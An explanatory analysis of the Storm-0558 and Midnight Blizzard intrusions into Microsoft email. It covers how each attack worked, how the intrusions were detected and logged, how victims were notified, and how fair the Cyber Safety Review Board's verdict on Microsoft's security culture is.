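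Early in the review, Microsoft had told the Board that the errors were "not material". At the House hearing, Smith said this part of the Board's report had surprised him most. He said that when he asked his staff about it, they explained that the theory about the cause had changed, but not in a way that gave anyone useful or actionable information. Congressman Clay Higgins said he didn't accept the answer as thoroughly honest, and Smith replied that he had said the same thing inside the company. Smith later told another member that Microsoft had updated the post "at least one time too few", according to the House Committee on Homeland Security.

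The staff's argument has some merit. The correction didn't change the list of victims or the advice to customers, and there was no new patch to install, so administrators who read it in November 2023 would not have needed to do anything.

The Board disagreed because customers also use such statements to decide how far to trust a provider, and the error was serious for that purpose. Microsoft had described three failures (the race condition, the undetected key in the dump and the missed scan) and said after each that it had corrected the issue. A reader would conclude that Microsoft had found the flaws that led to the theft and fixed them, but it had no evidence that any of them had. The Board saw the delay as a sign of a wider problem with Microsoft's security culture, but there was reason to correct the post whether or not the Board was right about that.

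In recommendation 15, the Board asks cloud providers to be open, from the start of an investigation, about what they don't know as well as what they do. Microsoft's September post partly met this standard by disclosing that logs were missing and calling theft from the dump only the "most probable" explanation. It fell short by describing the dump as though investigators had it.

Under recommendation 16, providers should promptly correct significant factual errors in their public statements. But the provider decides which errors are significant. Microsoft had already decided that these were not, and by the Board's account it published the correction only after repeated questions from the Board.

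## Who detected the intrusion, and what could the victims see?

The State Department's security team detected the intrusion on 15 June 2023, a month after the first known forgery, when it saw unusual access to the department's mail. Microsoft had not noticed the intrusion. The next day the team received several alerts from a rule it had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only with its most expensive government licence, which few if any of the other victims had bought.

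### How the alert worked

Exchange Online adds a record to this log, called MailItemsAccessed, when someone opens or downloads mail. CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025) lists what a record contains, including the user, the mailbox, the machine's internet address, and an AppId, which identifies the application that fetched the mail. The amount of detail about the mail itself depends on the application. Desktop Outlook copies whole folders to the user's computer, so the record names only the folder, and investigators have to assume a thief has everything in it. Browser versions of Outlook open messages one at a time, and the record identifies each message.

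Exchange Online also stops logging this activity for 24 hours if a mailbox generates more than 1,000 records within a 24-hour period. Fewer than one per cent of mailboxes reach this limit, so CISA treats reaching it as a possible sign of a break-in.

The State Department's team had three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the team used the log to list every application that opened mailboxes on its systems and establish how each one normally behaved. It then wrote rules that raised an alert when activity departed from those patterns.

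Suppose the agency official from the earlier examples reads her mail in desktop Outlook, and a scheduling tool also has access to her mailbox. Her records show the same two AppIds day after day. The mail service would treat a forger's request as hers, but if he used an application that nobody at the agency uses to fetch mail, a third AppId would appear in the log. CISA and FBI's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023) reports that in the real case, the agency, which it does not name as the State Department, became suspicious because the application did not normally access mail there.

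An unfamiliar AppId can also come from something innocent, such as a new tool. Big Yellow Taxi had produced false alarms before, and the Board says this activity could have looked normal. State's analysts rated the alert as moderate, investigated it anyway, and contacted Microsoft on Friday 16 June.

CISA and the FBI knew of no other log that would have revealed the intrusion. CISA later recreated the mail theft and concluded that the group could not have avoided leaving these records. Buying the log would not have been enough on its own. The Board heard that the log was so large that few organisations analysed it in detail, and that smaller ones would struggle to.

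### Ten days on the wrong theory

Microsoft soon identified the intruders as Storm-0558 because it recognised servers the group used. Storm-0558 had hidden its connections better in the past, and Microsoft believes an earlier disruption of the group's network forced it onto servers that were easier to identify.

Working out how the group got in took longer. Microsoft assumed, reasonably but wrongly, that the group had infected devices or stolen passwords, both of which are much more common than stealing a signing key. On Microsoft's initial advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suspected that the hackers were stealing tokens from devices, particularly iPhones and iPads. It spent the first two days of its investigation collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could, and learned nothing from them about the break-in.

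By 19 June, State had confirmed that the group had entered six of its accounts. On 21 June, the US government used a legal order to get a copy of the disk from a rented server the group was using, and State brought in the FBI. On 23 June, Microsoft told the Commerce Department that the department was also a victim.

Microsoft did not discover the forgery until 26 June, and the group kept reading mail in the meantime. State told the FBI that it had seen access to its mailboxes from 13 to 20 June, so the group was still getting in four days after State reported the intrusion to Microsoft. Those dates suggest that State detected the group within days of its first access. But first estimates in this case were unreliable. Microsoft initially told Commerce that the group had accessed its data on 21 June, and later logs showed that the first access was on 6 June.

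Microsoft was reluctant to share information before it understood the cause, and delayed contacting CISA. CISA itself approached the company while trying to reproduce the attack in a test tenant. Microsoft then confirmed that it could see CISA's experiment.

### What the group took

At least 391 of the 503 personal accounts the group entered were in the United States. The accounts probably belonged to people connected with the 22 victim organisations, and included Hotmail accounts of current and former employees of one government body. The 503 do not include work mailboxes, for which the Board gives no total. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from State, where the Board's counts add up to 13 accounts: six confirmed by 19 June, six more between 21 and 24 June, and one that investigators found through the seized server. CRN's *Microsoft's 'Inadequate' Security Behind Cloud Email Breach*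 cites earlier reports that the 60,000 emails came from 10 accounts. Those reports may have used an earlier count, or the group may have downloaded mail from only some of the accounts it entered.

Outside the United States, the victims included four government bodies, three companies and four educational institutions. Nobody knows how many emails the group took from the British organisations.

Microsoft gave the Board its figure of 22 organisations after months of further investigation, so that figure probably replaces the company's first estimate of about 25. The figures for personal accounts are harder to reconcile. Microsoft's *Mitigation for China-based threat actor activity*, published on 11 July 2023, referred to "a small number" of these accounts, which does not seem to fit the figure of 503. Microsoft may still have been counting, but it had given the FBI a list of affected accounts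 the day before.

The choice of American targets was easier to explain. The group read the mail of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Ambassador Nicholas Burns, Congressman Don Bacon and Daniel Kritenbrink, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia and the Pacific. The officials handled much of the US government's relationship with China, and Bacon belonged to the House Taiwan Caucus. State Department analysts quickly saw that the first accounts they identified belonged to people preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing. The known access began about a month before the trip, so the mail could have shown Chinese officials what the Americans planned to raise and where they might compromise, although no public account describes what the stolen messages contained.

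### Records that did not exist

After Microsoft told the other victims about the intrusion, they wanted to know which messages the group had read and since when, but most had no way to find out for themselves.

Microsoft announced MailItemsAccessed in January 2019 and in October decided to make customers buy a new licence for it, according to Tony Redmond in Practical 365's *Purview Audit Standard Searches Still Malfunctioning*. Exchange Online checked the user's licence before creating a record, so Microsoft had no old records to unlock after a breach for a customer without the premium licence.

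Microsoft switched on the premium logs for the Commerce Department, but they covered only activity from then on. The department asked for the data behind Microsoft's findings and received parts of its general audit logs and a list of internet addresses to search for. The Board found that these gaps kept Commerce from fully assessing the damage. The department collected the affected users' devices, temporarily suspended their mailboxes, and watched for further activity.

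CISA reports that Microsoft identified victims by searching MailItemsAccessed records for unexpected applications, but the Board says Microsoft had never collected those records for Commerce, so it evidently had another source of information. That source was probably Microsoft's internal logs, since the company told Commerce that part of its information came from logging available only to its own teams.

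The British victims had no premium logs either, so the NCSC could not verify what Microsoft said about the group's earlier activity. In both countries, Microsoft was the main source of evidence about how the hackers had used the key they stole from it. Its account may well be accurate, but the change in Commerce's dates is a reason for victims to want to check it.

### What Microsoft changed

On 19 July 2023, eight days after disclosing the breach, Microsoft promised to include detailed records of email access and more than 30 other types of log in its standard service at no extra cost. It also promised to keep standard logs for 180 days instead of 90. In Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, CISA's director, Jen Easterly, welcomed the decision and said CISA and Microsoft had been working on it for over a year. That work therefore began before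 the breach, but the timing of the announcement suggests that the breach helped bring about the decision.

The longer retention period took effect for new records on 17 October 2023, but standard customers had to wait longer for MailItemsAccessed, the most useful log. That month, Microsoft scheduled its preview for June 2024 and its full release by September. Redmond called the delay "simply unacceptable", arguing that Exchange Online already checked for one licence and could easily check for two. He accepted that extra storage for perhaps 100 million accounts would cost money, but noted that Microsoft's cloud business had just reported a gross margin of 73% on quarterly revenue of $31.8 billion.

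Federal agencies got the logs first. In February 2024, CISA announced that every agency using Microsoft's audit service would have them, regardless of licence. Other customers followed that spring, although some administrators had to correct their mailbox settings before the new records appeared, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Finally Delivers Promised Audit Events to Purview Audit Standard Tenants* (2024). CISA says the rollout ended in June 2024, but Microsoft's notice to administrators scheduled the last stage for mid-September.

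| | During the 2023 intrusion | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MailItemsAccessed | Premium licence only | Included in the standard service |
| Standard logs kept by default | 90 days | 180 days |
| Premium mail logs kept by default | One year | One year |
| Logs kept for ten years | Extra licence for each user | Extra licence for each user |

According to Microsoft's 2026 documentation, the log is on by default for users with its main enterprise licences, E3 and E5. Smaller organisations may have to check that it is on. In January 2025, CISA found that Microsoft's Business licences, which are for smaller companies, gave access to auditing but did not switch it on automatically, though Microsoft planned to change this. Customers on any licence had to turn on the recording of search terms, which can show what an intruder was looking for.

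In this intrusion, whether logs existed mattered more than how long they were kept. State reported the suspicious access a month after the first known forgery, well within even the old 90-day retention period. Longer retention would help determine whether the group had started earlier, which is still unknown. Logs going back 180 days from State's report would have reached mid-December 2022, but the flaw that allowed access to work mailboxes appeared at some point in 2022, so the logs would still not cover part of the possible period.

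The default also falls well short of the White House budget office's requirement that federal agencies keep Microsoft audit logs for at least 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in an archive. Government customers on the cheaper G3 licence still get 180 days, as kurtsh (2026) notes in *INFO*. To comply, an agency has to arrange in advance to export its logs or pay Microsoft to keep them longer. Microsoft says its ten-year option does not cover records created before the customer set it up.

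The Board said in recommendation 4 that selling detailed security logs as a paid extra "should stop". Microsoft had already committed to changing this for its most important logs, as the Board acknowledged, so the recommendation mainly put pressure on other providers. Microsoft still charges for longer retention, faster export and some additional detail.

In Recommendation 10, which is more ambitious, the Board asks cloud providers to agree on a minimum logging standard through a task force led by CISA. Providers would record every access to a customer's business data, including access by their own staff, keep the records for at least six months, and let the customer see them for free. Microsoft's 180-day retention period roughly meets the six-month minimum, but the company adopted it on its own before the recommendation existed, and its decision doesn't bind Amazon, Google or any other provider.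 The Board also noted that neither Microsoft nor other providers had comparable logs available for every kind of critical business data.

Free logs will probably help more with investigations than with detection. An organisation that has never looked at MailItemsAccessed can still search it after a warning and find out what mail the intruders accessed, which Commerce could not do. To detect the next intrusion on its own, it would need people to do the kind of work that State's team had done for three years.

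### Warnings that looked like spam

Microsoft started notifying affected organisations around 19 June and individuals around 4 July. It used text messages, emails to recovery addresses, pop-ups in its authenticator app, and special notices for people targeted by foreign governments. Some recipients took these for spam and ignored them.

Congressman Bacon received an email prompting him to change his password. He thought it looked strange and might be fraudulent, so he avoided the link and changed the password directly, as security training advises. He didn't realize from the email that anyone had read his mail. He learned that a month later from the FBI, which assured him that he had done nothing wrong. Changing the password could not have kept out someone with forged tokens. Microsoft sent him a fuller explanation at some point after the first email.

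When the FBI learned that some victims didn't know about the intrusion, it stopped concentrating on officials with the most sensitive information and set out to notify every account owner it could identify. By 25 July, it had identified nearly all the owners. In Britain, Microsoft sent notices to 63 prominent people between 4 and 14 July. The NCSC worried that some would ignore the notices, so it briefed the most sensitive victims itself, but identifying them first was slow and difficult.

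Privacy law added to the delay. Microsoft initially could not tell government agencies which of their employees had had mail stolen from personal accounts, and it suggested that the government get a warrant for the names. Such limits are reasonable because people generally don't want their email provider to discuss their private accounts with their employer. But here the limits also kept agencies from helping employees whom a foreign intelligence service had targeted because of their jobs.

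On 11 July, Microsoft told customers that if it had not contacted them, its investigations indicated they had not been affected. This was too reassuring for individuals, because notices were still going out in Britain that week and an account owner who had deleted a warning as spam could have concluded that he was safe.

The Board made three recommendations to address these failures. In recommendation 18, it asks cloud providers, the US government and phone makers to develop an unmistakable warning for serious cases, modelled on the "amber alerts" that US authorities send to phones when a child is abducted. The phone's operating system would display the warning, making it harder to confuse with a phishing email. Under recommendation 19, providers would identify compromised accounts that matter to national security, check that the owners had received the warning, and tell them what to do next.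 In recommendation 20, the Board calls for ways to connect victims with the right government agencies, foreign partners and one another, so that they don't each investigate the same intrusion alone.

Recommendation 19 would probably have helped Bacon most. It is also the easiest to carry out, because a provider can follow up an unanswered warning without waiting for phone makers or a new law. A phone alert would have reached him sooner, but criminals would have a reason to imitate it. Recommendation 20 would have been more useful to investigators such as the NCSC, though closer cooperation alone would not remove the legal limits on sharing victims' names.

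## How did a guessed password lead into Microsoft's corporate email?

The guessed password opened only an old test account, but that account gave Midnight Blizzard access to a test application with elevated rights in the tenant that Microsoft's own staff use. The group used those rights to give its own programs access to the mail system, so it didn't need the passwords of the executives whose mail it read.

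The hackers did not need a flaw in Exchange Online like the one that helped Storm-0558. In its first disclosure, Microsoft said the attack "was not the result of a vulnerability" in its products or services. That seems true, but it is a narrow defence, because the weakness lay in how Microsoft had set up its own accounts and applications. Customers therefore had no patch to install, and any organisation with a forgotten test application in a similar position had the same weakness.

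### A slow guess through home internet addresses

Identity providers usually look for password guessing by counting failed sign-ins on each account and watching for internet addresses that produce a lot of failures. In its technical account of 25 January 2024, Microsoft said the hackers avoided both checks by making few attempts on a limited number of accounts and sending their traffic through residential proxies, which relay it through home internet connections.

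Suppose an attacker tries two passwords a day on each of 20 accounts. If all 40 attempts fail and each comes from a different home IP address, Microsoft would see two failures per account and one per address each day, which looks like people mistyping their passwords. These numbers are illustrative because Microsoft has not published the real ones.

Guessing this slowly works only against weak passwords, so the test account probably had a common one. The account had no multifactor authentication, so a correct guess was enough to log in.

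Microsoft sells an alert for successful password sprays and says residential proxies tend to trigger its alerts for unfamiliar sign-ins. It hasn't said whether any alert went off in this case. It did say that if the same team set up the tenant today, company policy would ensure that multifactor authentication and "our active protections" were on, which suggests the old tenant lacked at least some of those protections too.

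### From the test account to the mailboxes

Each tenant has its own users and rules, so a password for a test tenant shouldn't open anything in the corporate one, but applications can work across tenants. A developer registers an application in one tenant, and administrators of other tenants can approve it and give it permissions there. Anyone who controls the original registration can usually add a new credential and sign in as the application in every tenant that has approved it. Microsoft hasn't confirmed that the hackers moved from the test tenant to the corporate one this way, but it is the simplest reading of the company's account.

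Once the hackers controlled the test application, they created more applications and a new user account to approve them in the corporate tenant. Then they used the old test application to give the new ones a role called full_access_as_app. A program with this role can open mailboxes across the organisation without a user signed in. The new applications signed in to Exchange Online and collected mail through Exchange Web Services, an interface that lets programs read mailboxes.

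The table shows how the permissions at each step led to the next. The last column gives an ordinary setting or practice that would have stopped the attack at that step.

| What the hackers held | What it allowed | What would have ended it |
|---|---|---|
| The password of a test account | Signing in to the test tenant | Multifactor authentication on the account |
| Control of the old test application | Using its elevated rights in the corporate tenant | Deleting the application, or removing its corporate rights, once nobody needed it |
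| A new user account able to give consent in the corporate tenant | Approving the hackers' own applications there | Letting only a few closely watched administrators approve applications |
| New applications with the full_access_as_app role | Opening staff mailboxes | Denying the test application the power to grant roles, and limiting mail applications to named mailboxes |
| Copies of emails and attachments | Searching them for passwords and other secrets | Keeping secrets out of email |

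The first two rows matter most. By the third, the hackers could probably create users and could certainly grant roles, and an intruder with those powers can often undo a setting that blocks them. For example, Microsoft recommends limiting applications to the mailboxes they need. That limit would have contained an ordinary mail program, but the hackers could grant a broader role.

The later steps were still easier to notice than the password guessing. Few programs have a good reason to read every mailbox in a company, so an administrator can reasonably set an alert for whenever a program receives a role that allows it. Microsoft's guidance to customers included a rule for this, but Microsoft did not say whether its own security team had such a rule running in November 2023.

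### Why the access outlasts a password reset

Suppose an intruder hijacks an administrator's account on Monday at the agency that bought a scheduling tool. The intruder registers an application called "Calendar Sync", gives it access to every mailbox, and creates a secret for it, a long random string that serves as the application's password. On Tuesday the agency notices the strange sign-in, resets the administrator's password, and turns on multifactor authentication, which locks the intruder out of the account.

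On Wednesday, Calendar Sync sends its own name and secret to Entra ID. Both are still valid, so Entra ID issues an access token and the application keeps reading mail. This doesn't require the administrator's password. The attacker needed the hijacked account only to set up the application.

To end the access, the agency has to find every application the intruder created and remove it, or at least revoke its secrets and permissions. Midnight Blizzard created several, as well as a user account. Microsoft notes that attackers also use such applications to hide their activity.

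### How Microsoft found the intrusion

Microsoft detected this intrusion itself on 12 January 2024, but had learned of the earlier one from the State Department. Its investigators found the activity by combining Exchange Web Services logs with what they knew of Midnight Blizzard's habits. Searching for known malicious IP addresses would not have worked, because the home connections the hackers used changed too often. By then the hackers had been at work for up to seven weeks, though Microsoft has not published when they opened the first mailbox.

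Microsoft removed the hackers' access to the email accounts on or about 13 January, according to its *Form 8-K* (2024), a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. That was much faster than its response to Storm-0558.

### What Microsoft has not explained

The biggest gap in Microsoft's explanation concerns the test application. Microsoft called the application's access to the corporate environment "elevated" but did not list its permissions, say who had granted them, or explain why a test needed them. The application could evidently grant other programs access to company mail, which is a lot of power for something nobody was using in production. A developer may have given it broad rights to save time and then moved on to other work. This is a guess, but such permissions commonly arise this way.

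Microsoft also declined to explain why the test account had no multifactor authentication, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft: Legacy account hacked by Russian APT had no MFA*. The company almost certainly knew the danger. TechTarget cites a September 2022 Microsoft post about attackers who broke into administrators' accounts that lacked multifactor authentication, then created a malicious OAuth application to tamper with the victim's email server. Microsoft published a similar warning on 12 December 2023, about two weeks after Midnight Blizzard's campaign against the company began.

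In a 2021 blog post, Microsoft said it was "auditing unused privileged accounts" and removing unnecessary access. Fortune (2024) cited the post and concluded that the hackers had got in through exactly the kind of gap this work was meant to close. The comparison is broadly fair, but nobody outside Microsoft knows whether the test account was itself privileged. The known privileges belonged to the application, which an audit of accounts alone could have missed.

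It is also unclear how many people's mail the hackers read. Microsoft has described the number only as "a very small percentage" of corporate accounts. In Miller's *TRANSCRIPT* (2024) of the June 2024 House hearing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, put the workforce at 225,924. One per cent of that would be about 2,260 people and a tenth of one per cent about 226, and either might count as very small. The choice of mailboxes probably mattered more than the number, since the victims included senior leaders and security and legal staff.

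### What the hackers did with the mail

The hackers initially looked for information about Midnight Blizzard itself, which made sense for a spy service. Microsoft tracks the group closely, and its security staff's emails could show what the company knew about the group's methods and servers. A reader of the January disclosure could have concluded that the theft was counter-intelligence and mattered little to anyone else.

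The stolen messages contained working credentials. On 8 March, Microsoft reported that the hackers were trying to use "secrets of different types", including some that customers had sent to Microsoft by email. Customers do this when they need help with a fault, for example. The hackers had also used the stolen mail to reach source code and internal systems. In February, they increased some parts of the attack, such as password sprays, as much as tenfold from an already large volume in January.

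Microsoft did not say which source code the hackers had reached or whether they had copied it. Source code can reveal flaws, and developers sometimes leave credentials in it, though it does not by itself give access to customer data. Microsoft thought the hackers might be using what they had taken to work out where to attack next.

The best public example of hackers using a stolen secret comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs. Gorrivan, Tarabay and Gorelick (2024) reported in *Government says Veterans Affairs and State Departments were swept up* that the hackers found a set of the department's credentials in the stolen mail. Around January 2024, they used the credentials to enter a test environment in the department's Microsoft cloud account for one second. Officials thought the hackers were checking whether the credentials worked, presumably to prepare for a larger break-in.

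The department learned of this from Microsoft in March, then changed the exposed credentials and other logins across its Microsoft environments. A Russian intelligence service may therefore have held a working login for roughly two months while the department had no reason to change it. The department reviewed the stolen emails and found no other credentials or sensitive messages. The damage seems to have been slight, but more because of what the hackers chose to do, or what the credentials gave access to, than because of the speed of Microsoft's warning.

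By this point, several of Microsoft's early assurances needed qualifying:

| Subject | Microsoft on 19 January 2024 | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | No evidence of access | The hackers reached some repositories |
| Customer environments | No evidence of access | The hackers briefly entered a Veterans Affairs test environment with stolen credentials |
| Production systems | No evidence of access | The hackers reached some internal systems, but Microsoft found no evidence that they had compromised the customer-facing systems it hosts |
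| AI systems | No evidence of access | Microsoft did not mention AI systems in its March update |

Microsoft's January statements may have been accurate when it made them. It issued them a week after discovering the intrusion and limited them to the evidence "to date". In March, it said that the signs of further access had appeared in recent weeks. The Veterans Affairs sign-in may have happened before or after 19 January. Still, a customer who read only the first disclosure would have had no reason to search old emails to Microsoft for passwords.

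### What Microsoft told investors

Microsoft made both disclosures to the securities regulator and on its blog. It filed the January report under the heading "Material Cybersecurity Incidents" but stated that the incident had not had a material impact on its operations. It had not yet determined whether the incident was reasonably likely to affect its finances.

In March, Microsoft's *Form 8-K/A* (2024) amended that filing. Microsoft told investors that the hackers had used, and were still using, what they had taken to get or try to get into its systems, and that "further unauthorized access may occur". It did not change its position on the financial impact, which is quite plausible for a company of its size. But materiality to shareholders is a poor measure of the harm to a government department whose passwords were in the mail, because Microsoft's shareholders mostly don't bear that harm.

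### Emergency Directive 24-02

CISA (2024) published its emergency directive on 11 April. Federal agencies had evidently received it earlier, since their first progress reports were due on 8 April.

CISA required any agency that knew or suspected that the hackers had its credentials to deal with those credentials immediately. By 30 April, the agency also had to reset credentials in the associated applications, switch off applications it no longer used, and search its logs of sign-ins and newly issued tokens for signs of misuse. By the same date, every agency whose mail the hackers had taken had to work out what its correspondence with the compromised Microsoft accounts contained and what harm could result.

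The order to check applications and tokens as well as passwords suited this case. If an agency had reset only its staff's passwords, a stolen application secret could have kept working, for the same reason that Calendar Sync survived in the earlier example.

The agencies relied on Microsoft to identify which emails the hackers had stolen. Microsoft promised metadata (details about each message, not its full text) to agencies whose stolen emails contained passwords or similar secrets. For all other stolen federal correspondence, it agreed to provide metadata if the National Cyber Investigative Joint Task Force asked for it. The task force had volunteered to be the government's single point of contact. The agencies were better off than the Commerce Department had been in 2023, because they could look up their own copies of the emails.

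CISA described the threat to customers more bluntly than Microsoft had, stating that the hackers were using the stolen details to gain, or try to gain, access to "Microsoft customer systems". Microsoft had said in March that it had no evidence of a compromise of the customer-facing systems it hosts. Both statements can be true, because a hacker can use a customer's stolen password to get into that customer's account without compromising the service that hosts it.

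The directive applied only to civilian agencies. CISA cannot issue such orders to the Defense Department, intelligence agencies, state governments or companies. It warned that other organisations might also be affected by the breach.

### Later notices to customers

Microsoft was still telling customers about stolen emails in late June 2024, more than five months after it detected the intrusion. Bloomberg Law's *More Microsoft Customers Learn Russian Hackers Saw Their Emails* (2024) covered the new notices. In a statement quoted in CRN's *Microsoft Expands Notices To Customers Over Russia-Linked Email Hack*, Microsoft said some recipients were learning of the theft for the first time, while others were getting more detail. It had built a secure website where approved people at each organisation could read the messages the hackers had taken from its correspondence.

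Giving customers the actual emails was more useful than a bare warning, since customers could search them for passwords. But an unexpected message about Russian hackers that asks staff to visit an unfamiliar website looks a lot like phishing. CIO Dive reported that recipients went on social media because they feared the message was phishing. Microsoft's warnings to the victims of Storm-0558 had run into the same problem a year earlier.

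Few of the affected organisations have come forward. The US Agency for Global Media, which broadcasts to countries that restrict the press, told Gorrivan and colleagues that Microsoft had notified it a couple of months earlier that hackers might have stolen some of its data. It said the data included no security information or sensitive personal data. The Peace Corps said only that its technical staff had been able to "mitigate the vulnerability" after a notice from Microsoft. Bloomberg had also reported that the theft exposed more than a dozen Texas state agencies and public universities. Microsoft declined to name its affected customers, so there is no public total.

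### The breach at Hewlett Packard Enterprise

On 24 January 2024, five days after Microsoft's first disclosure, the business computing company Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) reported that hackers it believed to be Midnight Blizzard had stolen its email too. The stolen mail belonged to a small percentage of its staff, including people in cybersecurity and sales. HPE confirmed that the mail system was Microsoft's Office 365, according to CRN's *HPE Hit By Midnight Blizzard Attack*.

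Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *Form 8-K* (2024) shows how hard this group is to remove. In June 2023, HPE received notice that hackers had taken a limited number of files from its SharePoint system. It brought in outside experts and took measures "intended to eradicate the activity". On 12 December it received a second notice, this time about its email. It then concluded that the hackers had been taking mail since May, so the June clean-up had evidently missed the email theft.

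HPE did not describe how the hackers got into the mailboxes, so it is unclear whether they used OAuth applications there too. The theft began about six months before the password spray on Microsoft, so the hackers cannot have used mail stolen from Microsoft to get in. HPE told investors that the incident had not materially affected its operations. It later told Maryland's attorney general, in its *Notice of Data Event*, that the breach may have affected the personal information of 33 state residents.

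### Did Microsoft ever get the hackers out?

Microsoft's January filing said only that it had removed the hackers' access to the email accounts. Seven weeks later, it called the attack "ongoing". Both statements can be true if the hackers lost access to the mailboxes in January and came back using secrets they had already copied. Closing the malicious applications could not recover the stolen mail, and each password in it might give the hackers access to another system until its owner changed it.

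Microsoft did not say the hackers were gone in its March filing or in the statements it gave with the customer notices that summer. In early July 2024, a spokesperson still referred to a continuing investigation. Nobody at the June hearing asked Smith whether the Russians could still get into Microsoft's corporate network. Congressman Dale Strong asked him that about the Chinese, and Smith replied, "No, not with anything they did before."

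CISA has since closed its directive. HSToday reports that the agency judged the directive's objectives achieved and its requirements out of date. That decision concerns the work CISA had ordered federal agencies to do, and doesn't establish that the hackers lost all access to Microsoft, which was never a condition for closing the directive.

Midnight Blizzard has stayed active. Microsoft attributed a 2026 campaign against hotel sign-in portals to a sub-cluster of the group. The campaign did not depend on access to Microsoft's systems, so it is not evidence that the hackers kept any. It does fit the pattern of the 2023 intrusion, in which the group got much further with a valid login than most attackers get with a software flaw.

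## What did the Cyber Safety Review Board conclude, and is its verdict fair?

The Board's main conclusions about Microsoft were that the company could have prevented the Storm-0558 intrusion and that its security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul". The evidence for the first is strong. The Board inferred the second from the company's mistakes, and this inference is more convincing about how Microsoft ran its sign-in systems than about the company as a whole.

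### How the Board worked

The Biden administration created the Board in 2021, after decades of calls for a cyber equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent US agency that investigates plane crashes. The Board was much weaker than that agency. In July 2024, the investigative news organisation ProPublica described it as 15 unpaid volunteers, eight from government and seven from the private sector, with no full-time staff, dedicated funding or subpoena power. It also had no regulatory powers, as CRN noted in *Microsoft Slammed By U.S. Board Over Cloud Email Breach*. It was part of the Department of Homeland Security, and Robert Silvers, an under secretary there, chaired it.

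Twelve members took part in the Microsoft review, the Board's third. Eight were senior officials, including representatives of the NSA, the FBI, CISA and the Defense Department. The other four were deputy chair Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank; Jerry Davis of Truist Bank; Chris Novak of Verizon; and Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security.

The Board heard from 20 organisations, all of which took part voluntarily. They were Microsoft, ten public bodies (counting Congressman Bacon's office) and nine companies that sell cloud or security products. The Board said Microsoft had cooperated fully and, it believed, had answered every question to the best of its ability. But the Board could not compel the company to hand over internal emails or budgets. It also could not force an answer when Microsoft cited legal privilege and declined to describe its deliberations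 over an inaccurate blog post.

More than 40 of the report's 179 footnotes contain only the word "Anonymized", so outsiders can't tell who supplied those facts or what interest they had. This affects the verdict less than it might, because the Board learned about the halted key rotation, the missing check in Exchange Online and the compromised laptop mainly from Microsoft.

### The seven grounds

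The Board gave seven grounds for calling Microsoft's security culture inadequate. In the last column of the table, we assess how far each one supports that conclusion.

| Ground | What the facts establish | Support for a finding about culture |
|---|---|---|
| A "cascade" of avoidable errors | Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys, and Exchange Online accepted the wrong kind of key | Strong for the rotation, which was a decision; weaker for the missing check, which was a misunderstanding |
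| Microsoft did not detect the compromise of its own key | The State Department noticed the intrusion first | Moderate; it shows a gap in monitoring but not the reason for it |
| Other cloud providers had safeguards that Microsoft lacked | Rivals described their safeguards to the Board | Fairly strong, if the descriptions are accurate |
| Microsoft let a compromised laptop from an acquired company onto its network | Microsoft believes this happened in 2021 | Weak on its own |
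| Microsoft was slow to correct its account of the theft | It knew of the errors by November 2023 and corrected them in March 2024 | Strong on openness, but says little about engineering |
| Midnight Blizzard got into Microsoft's corporate email | Microsoft disclosed this itself | Moderate; the Board did not investigate it |
| Microsoft's products are so important that it must meet the highest standards | More than a billion customers depend on them | None; this sets the standard for judging the other six |

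The seventh ground explains why the Board was so demanding. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Homeland Security, said Microsoft supplies an estimated 85 per cent of the federal government's productivity software. A security culture that would be adequate at a smaller supplier could fall short at a company the government relies on so heavily.

### Microsoft accepts the findings

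Microsoft did not dispute the verdict. The day the report came out, it said that recent events had shown a need for "a new culture of engineering security" in its own networks (Bajak, 2024, *Microsoft committed a ‘cascade of errors’*). It added that the hackers were well-resourced state groups that operate "without meaningful deterrence".

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went further in his written testimony to the House committee on 13 June 2024. In *Microsoft’s work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, Smith (2024) accepted responsibility for every issue the Board had raised, "without equivocation or hesitation", and apologised to those affected. He said that 16 of the Board's 25 recommendations applied to Microsoft, four to Microsoft specifically and 12 to all cloud providers, and that the company was acting on all 16.

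This is good evidence that the Board got its facts right, since Microsoft knew them better than anyone and the committee's chairman, Mark Green, had invited Smith to point out mistakes. It is weaker evidence that the Board was right about Microsoft's culture, because a company that sells so much to the government had good reason to accept that finding whether or not it agreed.

Smith also argued that the threat had grown. He said that Russia's SVR used to withdraw when a victim discovered it but now fought to keep its access, which fits Midnight Blizzard's behaviour after January 2024. He also said that Microsoft detected 345 million attacks on its customers every day, a figure that committee members rounded and repeated several times. These seem to be password attacks, since he put those at almost 4,000 per second, or about 345 million a day. The figure is less relevant to the two breaches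 because Storm-0558 didn't need a password, and multifactor authentication would have stopped Midnight Blizzard from getting in with a guessed one.

The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) described Smith as accepting responsibility at times but also deflecting criticism. That description seems fair, although his call for the government to impose consequences on state hackers contradicts none of the Board's findings.

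### From avoidable errors to a bad culture

The Board's argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Microsoft made a series of errors that it could have avoided.
2. If it had avoided certain of these errors, the attack would have failed or done much less damage.
3. Any one of the errors "might be understandable".
4. A well-governed company would not have made all of them.
5. Therefore the errors point to a failure of governance and of security culture.

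The facts support the first two steps well, since either retiring the 2016 key on time or checking who issued it would have kept Storm-0558 out of work mailboxes. The Board adds that Microsoft itself could probably have stopped or detected the attack by looking for tokens that didn't match the way its systems generated them. Some of the other errors probably made no difference to the outcome. Better logs might have shown how the key left the company but probably wouldn't have kept it there, and nobody has established that the compromised laptop led to the theft.

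The fourth step, which the Board never states outright, is the weakest. Suppose a well-run company has five independent safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. An attacker who has to get past all five will succeed about once in 100,000 attempts. Anyone who investigates that success will find five failures, and the company will look careless. Investigators mostly see attacks that worked, so a long list of failures is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems.

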